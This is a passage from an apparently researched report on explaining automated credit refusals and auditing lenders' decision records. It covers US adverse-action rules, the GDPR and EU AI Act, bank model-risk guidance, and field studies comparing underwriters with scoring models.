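A scorecard gives each factor its own points and adds them up, but more complex models can respond to combinations of factors. Suppose such a model gives a typical applicant a 5% risk of default. High card balances alone would raise this to 6%, a short credit history alone would raise it to 7%, and both together would raise it to 16%. The balances account for 1 percentage point of the combined increase and the history for 10 if the lender counts the balances first, but the split is 9 and 2 if it counts the history first. The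 Shapley value, a widely used way to divide up a prediction, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives 5 percentage points to the balances and 6 to the history.

That average is fair to both factors, but it doesn't show that fixing either problem alone would have brought the applicant below the 12% threshold, which is the most useful fact for her. It is also hard to check against Regulation B, because both methods in the comments compare an applicant's points on each factor, and this model has no such points until the lender chooses how to divide up the prediction. The comments allow other methods that give "substantially similar" results, but don't explain how to test that for a model of this kind.

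### What US lenders must tell applicants

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending. Under section 1002.9, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, points out in a letter to Congress that a lender can't meet this requirement just by saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

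The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to the comments, more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must include it in the notice, even though she may not see the connection. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she has not lived there long enough.

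If the lender used a report from a credit reference agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These key factors do not replace the ECOA reasons, because they explain the agency's score and not the lender's decision. Her score might be low mainly because of a short credit history, while the lender refused her because the loan was too large for her income.

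PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses rental history to show that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If it came from an agency, she can get her file and look for mistakes. If she supplied it herself, the FCRA duty does not arise, but ECOA still entitles her to the lender's reasons.

The FCRA also covers decisions outside lending, such as whether to open a bank account, but it doesn't require a statement of reasons for them. Its notice requirements are also hard to enforce because, according to the National Consumer Law Center, many courts have held that a 2003 amendment stops customers from suing over violations.

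### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concludes that a lender cannot justify breaching this duty by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by the National Consumer Law Center).

The CFPB's sample notice for lenders has a checklist of common reasons. Under Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024), a lender may not tick the nearest item if that was not the real reason. If a model refused someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be inadequate. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

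The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided that the agency should not rely on the documents during its review. The American Bankers Association welcomed the move, arguing that the CFPB had too often labelled rules, which require public consultation, as guidance. Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

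Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars were statements of policy and created no duties. Congress put the requirement in ECOA itself, and Regulation B's comments already rule out ticking the closest item on the checklist. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes described in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, not the duty to give reasons. Lenders probably face less risk of enforcement by the agency, though, which according to Morgan Lewis has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law.

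### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit.

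An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given CK enough of an explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency owed her nothing more. CK challenged that decision in another court. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earn each value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

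In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency must explain to CK, the customer who was refused, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be intelligible enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency must also explain why the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

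The Court derived these requirements from the customer's right under Article 22 to give her point of view and contest the decision, because she cannot properly use that right without understanding the reasons. An EU lender might tell the applicant with 160 points that clearing her card balances would have avoided automatic refusal, but that correcting the missed payments alone would not. A US notice could name only the two factors. The EU lender would still have some choice about what to tell her, because she could also have reached 200 points with a perfect payment record and no recent credit applications.

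A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. In some cases, an official may therefore be able to test an explanation more fully than the customer can.

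In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine against a financial company for failing to adequately explain its automatic rejections of credit card applications. The applicants had good credit and had asked for the reasons. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) reports that the commissioner counted the company's cooperation as a significant mitigating factor in setting the fine. The fine was for breaching duties to inform customers and give them access to their data, so it does not show that the refusals were unlawful.

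These GDPR duties apply to automated decisions, including scores that a lender relies on heavily, as in the SCHUFA case. They may not help an applicant if an underwriter weighed the score against other evidence before refusing them. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by covering significant decisions based on output from a high-risk system, such as one for consumer credit scoring, even if a person took part. The firm must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides a right to this explanation.

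In October 2025, Clyde & Co gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants may have to wait until the postponed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 before they can use it against lenders.

### What a reviewer needs to do with reasons

An underwriter who refuses an application on her own grounds changes the reasons that the lender must give. Under the CFPB comments, if an applicant passes the scorecard but an underwriter then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed, even if the scorecard used some of the same factors. If the score falls in the review band, which the comments call a "gray band", and the underwriter then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the underwriter's assessment.

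Suppose an underwriter reviews an applicant with 205 points, calls her employer and learns that her job ends next month. If the underwriter refuses her for that reason but leaves the software's suggested codes on the form, the notice will list her card balances as the reason. The applicant may spend a year paying them off and apply again without having dealt with the real objection. The underwriter therefore has to record the actual reasons when making the decision, a step that is easy to skip if the form fills in the model's reasons by default.

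A reviewer who reconsiders a refusal at the customer's request needs more than the reason codes. Suppose the applicant with 160 points replies that the credit agency recorded her card limit as $1,000 when it is $10,000, and encloses a statement. She owes $900, so she is using 9% of her limit, not 90%. If 9% earns the full 60 points for that factor, her total rises to 205 and she should not have received an automatic refusal.

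To find this out, the reviewer must be able to see the figure the model used and its source, then rerun the scorecard with the correct figure. If her screen shows only "card balances too high", she can believe the statement and still not know whether it matters. She would probably treat this applicant the same way as one who proves that the missed payments belong to someone else, although only the first correction changes the outcome. An applicant whose correction doesn't change the outcome should also hear which reasons remain, or she may conclude that nobody read her evidence.

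Rerunning the scorecard can test an applicant's response only if it concerns data the scorecard uses. If she writes that she missed the payments while in hospital and has since returned to work, her points stay the same. The reviewer then has to judge whether the missed payments are still a good guide to how she will repay. Human review can add to the scorecard by considering this sort of evidence. If the reviewer still refuses the application, the reasons should address the applicant's explanation.

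### Objections to giving reasons

Lenders worry that disclosure will help people game the model. An applicant who learns that her balances are too high a share of her limits could pay off some debt, which makes her a safer borrower. She could also open another card, which raises her total limit without reducing what she owes. If many people opened cards for this reason, borrowers with 205 points would default more often than the lender expected, and the lender would have to adjust the scorecard.

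This objection is more serious for some factors than for others. In the example scorecard, the applicant would lose some of the points gained from the new card, because recent applications also count. Lenders can also prefer factors that applicants can't easily improve without becoming less risky. Neither the US notice nor the EU explanation has to include the full formula. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s and still use credit scores, which suggests that gaming has been manageable in credit. The objection is stronger in fraud detection. A thief who learns that the bank blocked his payment because of an unfamiliar device knows what to change before trying again.

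Another objection is that reasons can mislead people who trust them. An applicant may correct the first item on the list and still be 10 points short, or receive a different list after the lender retrains its model. The lender also gains from choosing reasons that are difficult to dispute, because every challenge takes up a reviewer's time. In the example, both of the CFPB's methods are legitimate, but an applicant is more likely to challenge "missed payments" than "length of credit history".

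Giving no reasons would leave the applicant worse off, since she could not discover even a simple mistake in her file. The lender can reduce the problem by choosing its method before it sees who complains, and by telling applicants whether fixing a listed factor would have been enough for approval. It can also retrain the model on several samples of past borrowers and count how often an applicant's first reason changes. If the reason keeps switching between how much of her credit limits she uses and how many of her cards are nearly full, the lender should group the two as one reason, card debt. In the earlier example, grouping them restores the 23-point shortfall and puts card debt back at the top of the list. If the reason switches between unrelated factors, a simpler model with separate points for each factor may be worth some loss of accuracy.

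## Keeping records that an auditor can check

A lender may give an applicant honest reasons for a refusal but be unable to support them a year later, because it has retrained the model, changed its thresholds or lost the underwriter. An auditor needs much more than a copy of the refusal notice to reconstruct the decision and check it.

### What to store

Suppose a US lender uses the 300-point scorecard described above. It automatically refuses applicants with fewer than 200 points, approves those with 250 or more, and sends the rest to underwriters. To reconstruct one decision, an auditor needs the following.

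| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood, with their sources and dates | Credit agencies update their files, so the lender can't fetch the same data again |
| The version of the model, including the steps that prepare its inputs | Retraining can change an applicant's score |
| The version of the thresholds and policy rules | The same score may now lead to a different route |
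| The score and the points on each factor | A rerun should give the same figures |
| The reason for the routing | A borderline score, a large loan and a colleague's request look alike once the case is in the queue |
| What the reviewer saw | She could not weigh a document that never reached her screen |
| The reviewer's identity and the time she spent | They show whether she had the authority and a realistic chance to judge the case |
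| The outcome, any override and the reasons | They should match the notice that the applicant received |

The lender has to save these records when it makes the decision, and add later corrections as new entries instead of overwriting the old ones. An explanation written after a complaint is weak evidence of what the underwriter thought at the time.

An auditor can test the automated part of these records by rerunning old cases. If she picks 149 decisions at random and every rerun gives the recorded score and route, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all the records would fail the same test. She can't rerun an underwriter's judgment, so she has to rely on what the lender wrote down about it.

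### A refusal challenged a year later

In March 2026, an applicant scores 212 points. An underwriter spends four minutes on her application and refuses it, giving "card balances too high" as the main reason. A year later, the applicant discovers that the credit agency recorded one of her card limits as $1,000 when it was $10,000, and she asks the lender to look at her application again.

By then, the agency has corrected her file and she has paid off another loan. The lender has retrained its scorecard and raised the threshold for automatic refusal to 210 points. Its staff could now rerun her application in several ways.

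| Applicant's data | Scorecard and thresholds | Points | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | March 2027 | 262 | Automatic approval |
| March 2026 | March 2027 | 191 | Automatic refusal |
| March 2026 | March 2026 | 212 | Underwriter |
| March 2026, with the card limit corrected | March 2026 | 257 | Automatic approval |

The 262 points show that the lender would lend to her today, but not whether it treated her properly last year. The 191 points reflect a decision that nobody made, and could mislead a complaints handler into thinking the error was harmless. Rerunning the old data on the old scorecard confirms that the record is complete. Only the rerun with the corrected limit answers her complaint. It shows that the mistake lowered her score by 45 points, and that without it the lender would have approved her before any underwriter saw the file.

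Regulation B requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling her the decision, so the lender should still have her data. The rule doesn't expressly require the lender to keep a working copy of the old scorecard, and it couldn't produce the score of 257 without one.

The lender's next step depends on what the underwriter saw. If his screen showed only a reason code, he had little chance of noticing the mistake, and the lender should change the screen. If the applicant had attached a card statement and the underwriter opened it, he missed the evidence, and a colleague should look at his other refusals. If he never opened it, he may have been short of time. A lender that kept no log can't tell which of these happened.

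When a lender buys its model, the supplier may hold the code and run only the latest version, which can make past decisions harder to check. The lender can require the supplier to preserve old versions. If the model is a scorecard, the lender can also save the table of points so that an auditor can add up the score by hand. This doesn't work for a model that responds to combinations of factors, because the figures saved for one case don't show what the result would have been with a corrected input.

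### US guidance on models

Bank supervisors usually examine how a bank manages its models as a whole. For 15 years, the main US text on this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, expected banks to document the design of each model and the data behind it, justify any substitute data, record adjustments based on judgement, and test how the model behaves with extreme inputs.

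The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on lending volumes lacks the right incentives, and a junior analyst whom managers can ignore lacks influence. The agencies also warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that favour them. A sales team, for instance, has more reason to complain about a scorecard that refuses too many applicants than one that approves too many.

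SR 11-7 also required banks to track overrides and analyse the reasons for them, because a high rate of overrides, or overrides that regularly improve on the model, can mean that the model needs rebuilding.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this text with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and describes three parts of validation. The first checks that the model's design makes sense. The second, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened, so it can test calibration. Because of selective labels, a lender can do this only on the loans it made. The third, ongoing monitoring, tests whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

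The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the covering letter to SR 11-7, applied the earlier guidance to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, adjusted for size and complexity. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Under a footnote to SR 26-2, supervisors can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A lender that can't give accurate reasons for a refusal therefore still breaks ECOA.

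Several smaller changes weaken supervision of how cases are routed. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them from its definition of a model. The scorecard in the example is a model, but the rule that sends applicants with 200 to 249 points to an underwriter may not be. A bank could therefore validate the scorecard thoroughly and never check the referrals. The section on monitoring also omits the passage on overrides that appeared in the earlier guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

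The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused models, and now it covers only "adverse financial consequences". The loss to a wrongly refused applicant already fitted the 2011 definition poorly, because the agencies' examples were mostly harms to the bank, and it fits the new definition less well.

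The agencies present the revision as a way to match the work to the risk. There is a good case for that, because a small bank with one simple scorecard gains little from a large trading bank's validation programme. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. But an examiner who finds that a bank has no usable records now has to connect this to a broken law or an unsafe practice before criticising the bank.

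### Systems outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose suitable controls for them under their own governance. In April, the OCC announced that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the request had not yet been issued and would gather opinions without imposing rules. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

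In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that its members may use when examining banks' use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal regulators are asking whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

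The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It creates no new requirements. Examiners may sort each use of AI into one of four tiers, based on factors such as how serious and reversible the decisions are. Another factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that would support an adverse-action notice. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

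The framework also covers records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, which advises banks to make sure they can preserve prompts and activity logs. These records need to hold more than those for a scorecard, because a generative system can give different answers to the same prompt and an auditor who reruns it may not get the original output. Suppose such a system summarises an applicant's payslips for an underwriter and leaves out a regular bonus. The underwriter would look careless to an auditor who had only the payslips, so the auditor also needs the exact summary she read.

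### The EU, the UK and Canada

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the firm that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

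For credit scoring, these duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027. They leave lenders a lot of choice. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match, so a lender's automatic log of its scoring model might omit the underwriter. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short for the applicant who complained after a year, although a lender that expects later complaints could hardly call that period appropriate.

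The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the EU AI Act with existing banking law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions, but Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that the Act's concessions to financial firms don't extend to human oversight. Because banking supervision is mainly concerned with financial stability and the Act with fundamental rights, files that satisfy a bank's supervisor may lack the evidence that a refused applicant needs.

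The UK's main text is *SS1/23* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. It took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development, validation and risk mitigation, according to the consultancy Broadstone (2024). *SS1/23* applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so it excludes other lenders, even those that use a model to refuse most of their applicants.

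Canada's Guideline E-23 covers more firms because it applies to both banks and insurers. Issued by their federal supervisor, it includes AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Like SR 26-2 and SS1/23, it is about how a firm manages its models. A firm with an excellent model inventory may still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

### Testing how cases reach a person

Good records let an auditor check whether a lender followed its referral rule. Suppose the rule sends applicants with 200 to 249 points to an underwriter, and 2,000 applicants scored in that range last month. The auditor finds that 1,940 of them reached an underwriter and that the system approved the other 60 by itself. She can look up those 60, discover that they all applied while the referral queue was offline, and ask the lender to review them.

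Suppose staff can pull out any automatically approved application they think looks wrong. They pull out 300 and refuse 90, without recording why. They may have spotted forged payslips, or they may have reacted to applicants' names or neighbourhoods. The auditor can compare refusal rates between groups, but if they differ, she can't tell which explanation is right. She also can't identify applications that looked just as odd but were never pulled out.

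The lender can keep this discretion and make it easier to check by requiring staff to record a reason before opening a full review. If staff pulled out 120 applications because a payslip looked altered, the auditor can check how many of those payslips were false. If most were, the lender could turn the suspicion into a written rule. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists escalation and override procedures among the documents that banks may want ready for examiners.

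Firms may abolish discretion because it is hard to audit. An underwriter may correctly sense that a business plan doesn't add up before she can say why, and a lender that allows referrals only for listed reasons will lose some of those warnings. An "other" category with a sentence of explanation keeps them, although a hurried reviewer can also use it to avoid thinking about the reason.

A rule that passes the auditor's test may still be bad. The lender could send every applicant who scores between 200 and 249 points to an underwriter, even though the people who most need a second look score 180. The lender needs evidence about outcomes, including from random audits of automated cases, to detect this problem.

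### What records cannot prove

An auditor can use records to detect a careless review more easily than to confirm a careful one. If an underwriter confirmed 300 refusals in a seven-hour day, she spent an average of at most 84 seconds on each, and few people would call that careful reading. But if she had a file open for four minutes, she could have been reading it closely or talking on the phone. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's warning that a nominal approval, little more than a click, won't necessarily be meaningful oversight. A log of the click doesn't show whether the reviewer considered the decision carefully.

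Adding more fields to the form helps only a little, because reviewers can choose the first reason on the menu or paste in a sentence they wrote for an earlier case. To learn whether a reviewer decided correctly, the lender needs an independent second judgement or the test cases with known errors described earlier.

Detailed records also conflict with privacy law. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A full decision record may contain payslips, bank statements and an applicant's account of her stay in hospital. The lender has a weaker case for keeping these if it refused her, since it has no loan to manage. The timings and screen logs are also personal data about the underwriter, and recording them amounts to close monitoring of her work. The OCC's framework contains a similar tension. Examiners may look for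 preserved records of an AI system's actions, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists sensitive information in prompts and logs as a risk.

A lender can reduce the conflict by storing only the data the model used and the documents the reviewer opened, and by restricting who can read these records. It can delete them once the time for a challenge has passed, and postpone deletion if the applicant complains. Anonymous totals are enough to track how often underwriters override the scorecard, but not to settle an individual dispute. If the lender in the example had deleted its file after six months, a later data breach could not have exposed the applicant's finances, but she would have lost the evidence that a wrong card limit had led to her rejection.

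## Human review of credit applications

Loan applicants can usually wait a day or two for an answer, which gives lenders more time for human review than card issuers have. Whether the review improves the decision depends largely on what the underwriter can find out in that time and on what the lender pays her for.

### Which applications reach an underwriter

The lender referred the woman's £8,000 application to an underwriter because her score of 6% fell between its two thresholds. Lenders also refer applications because of problems the score does not capture.

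| Reason for referral | Example | What an underwriter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Score near a cut-off | A score of 6% with thresholds of 4% and 12% | Look for evidence that would move the applicant clearly to one side |
| Thin file | Someone who has just moved to the country | Ask for rent receipts or foreign loan records |
| Conflicting file | The form and the credit file name different employers | Find out which is right |
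| Unverified income | A self-employed decorator with no payslips | Read tax returns and bank statements |
| Large amount | A loan several times the usual size | Check the whole file, since a default would cost far more than the review |
| Policy exception | A parent whose pay is low only while on leave | Decide whether the rule makes sense in this case |

Unverified income is a problem even with a well-calibrated model. If an applicant writes that she earns £3,000 a month but actually earns £2,000, her 6% score is for someone who earns more than she does. The underwriter has to check her income before the score is of much use.

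*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, draws partly on interviews with staff to describe how these referrals work in German banks. A credit agency's score feeds into the bank's own "traffic light" model. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision.

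The customer also deals with front-desk staff, who take the application and help her avoid mistakes on the form. They can see her score but have no authority to change a clear green or red result. A customer refused in person may therefore wrongly believe that the staff member who told her made the decision.

One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He had not expected the bank to be able to lend to them, but a caseworker told him to process the application manually. The parents' low income was temporary, which the standard rules could not take into account. Another adviser might have turned them away without asking the caseworker. A bank can make such exceptions depend less on which adviser a customer sees by adding "temporary fall in income" to its referral criteria.

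Most of the systems HIIG describes apply fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI is still uncommon in German credit checks. Some of the employees interviewed didn't know which kind their bank used. HIIG warns that staff who don't understand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or distrust them too much. The interviews describe how a referral happens, but they can't show how often analysts change the outcome or whether they are right to do so.

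### What each mistake costs

When a borrower defaults, the lender loses much of the principal, while a wrong refusal costs it only the profit on one loan. Suppose the lender loses an average of £5,000 when an £8,000 loan defaults, after counting instalments and recoveries, and earns £800 when one is repaid. It then needs more than six repaid loans to make up for one default. Using the earlier formula, it should refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 800/5,800, or 13.8%, if no underwriter is available.

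An underwriter can also change the loan, an option a fraud analyst rarely has. Lending £8,000 to an applicant with a 16% risk of default would lose £128 on average. If the underwriter offers £4,000 instead, the profit from repayment and the loss from default both halve, so the threshold stays the same. But the smaller instalments might reduce the applicant's risk to 10%. The lender would then earn £110 on average, and the applicant would get half of what she wanted.

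These figures leave out what applicants lose when they are wrongly refused, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) note in *Machine + Man* that this missing information also makes research harder, because most loan data omit good borrowers whom lenders rejected.

An underwriter also has incentives unrelated to the applicant. Her bad approvals are much more likely to come to light than her bad refusals, so she has a reason to be cautious. If her employer pays her by the number of loans she makes, she has a reason to be lenient instead.

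### Loan officers compared with models

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the US introduced automated underwriting while keeping its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each application to the automated system or a human underwriter, with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million of these applications, which came from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states and led to about 140,000 loans.

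The human underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the automated loans made 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The automated loans' default rate was also 1.6 points lower, a relative improvement of 6.8%, although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so the results come from a much riskier market than most bank lending. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. In their uncensored sample of roughly 18,900 loans, the profit gap was similar, at 2.5 points.

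Part of the gap seems to come from underwriters trying to win business. Lenders bid against each other for a dealership's loans, so underwriters have to offer attractive terms to win them. For high-risk borrowers, this lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on loans above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a disproportionate number of loans just below that limit, at lower rates than the automated system charged and to riskier borrowers. After 36 months, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 points lower for the automated system. Its profit on those loans was 7.5 points higher, nearly three times the overall gap.

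The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters did about as well as the automated system on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results declined as loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the likely size of the error in a forecast of default. In one comparison, the automated system's profit advantage was 4.2 points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income, and 1.8 points for everyone else. These results complicate the design of a review band, because confidence-based escalation would send many of these difficult applications to a person.

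However, the experiment compared human underwriting with full automation and did not test underwriters as reviewers of cases that a model had flagged as doubtful. It also measured profit per loan made. An underwriter who correctly approves someone the system would have refused adds to total profit, but lowers profit per loan if the new loan earns less than the others on average.

Costello and colleagues tested something closer to human review. They worked with Credit2B, a US company that scores businesses for suppliers that let customers pay later. Its neural network recommends a credit line for each customer. The experiment, in November 2018, covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers in total. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit line using their own knowledge, while the other half saw only the recommendation.

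With the slider, the gap between suppliers' actual lending and the model's recommendation grew 18% more than in the control group. Suppliers moved credit between customers without lending more in total, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Much of the credit they moved went to customers with weaker scores, which suggests that suppliers mainly used the slider for businesses they thought the model had underrated.

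Suppliers with the slider had customers who paid more promptly and had better later scores than the control group's. All of this improvement came from very opaque private firms, which had no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk, except where suppliers were competing for the same customer. In those cases, suppliers with the slider took on worse risks but won more future orders. They may have knowingly accepted the extra risk to win those orders, whereas the model was trained only to predict late payment.

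The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider was introduced, so later losses could change the results. Some suppliers in the control group could already depart from the recommendation, which may have made the slider look less useful than it was. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

People in the two experiments had different information, which may explain why the results appear to disagree about hard cases. A supplier might visit a customer's premises and know about its upcoming orders, information that a scoring company doesn't have. An underwriter at the car lender probably had little beyond the application and the credit file. People seem to help mainly when a file is hard to judge because information is missing, rather than because its contents are complicated.

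*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a small-business lender where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. Instructions may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

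This gives a lender reason to refer a thin file only if the underwriter has time to ask for the rent receipts. If she has to decide from the data the model has already used, the referral adds delay and probably does little to improve the decision.

### When the underwriters are the problem

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a US student lender, let its underwriters depart from the model with few controls. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the case. It denied the allegations in the settlement agreement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*) and admitted no violation.

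Earnest's models recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, according to the attorney general, underwriters could override both recommendations on their own until 2018. Earnest gave them a five-page list of factors to consider, but it had no instructions on how to weigh the factors and no practice of recording the reasons for an exception. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model had recommended a higher rate.

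The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that human review at a student loan lender led to different outcomes for some applicants with similar finances. A single manual adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold, and staff worried in internal messages that colleagues were misapplying these adjustments. The attorney general's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), lists "arbitrary human-based loan assessments" among the unfair practices, alongside complaints about the lender's models.

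One complaint about the models concerned a factor based on the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another concerned a rule that automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Removing the underwriters would have fixed neither problem. It might not have removed the effects of their discretion either, because a model trained on underwriters' choices can reproduce their inconsistencies. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions on refinancing.

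Earnest's staff also had trouble explaining refusals. They chose reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the educational factors in the lending models, so when the real reason was missing they picked another. Later, Earnest used a separate model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how it had reached the decision.

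Under the settlement, Earnest must test its underwriting models for discrimination every year. It must also record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction and the outcome. In *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the law firm Frost Brown Todd advises other lenders to require senior approval for discretionary decisions and to compare pairs of applicants with similar finances. Senior approval takes time and may discourage good exceptions, such as the mortgage for the German parents. Requiring underwriters to record their reasons, as described earlier, would have smaller drawbacks.

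### US law after the change to Regulation B

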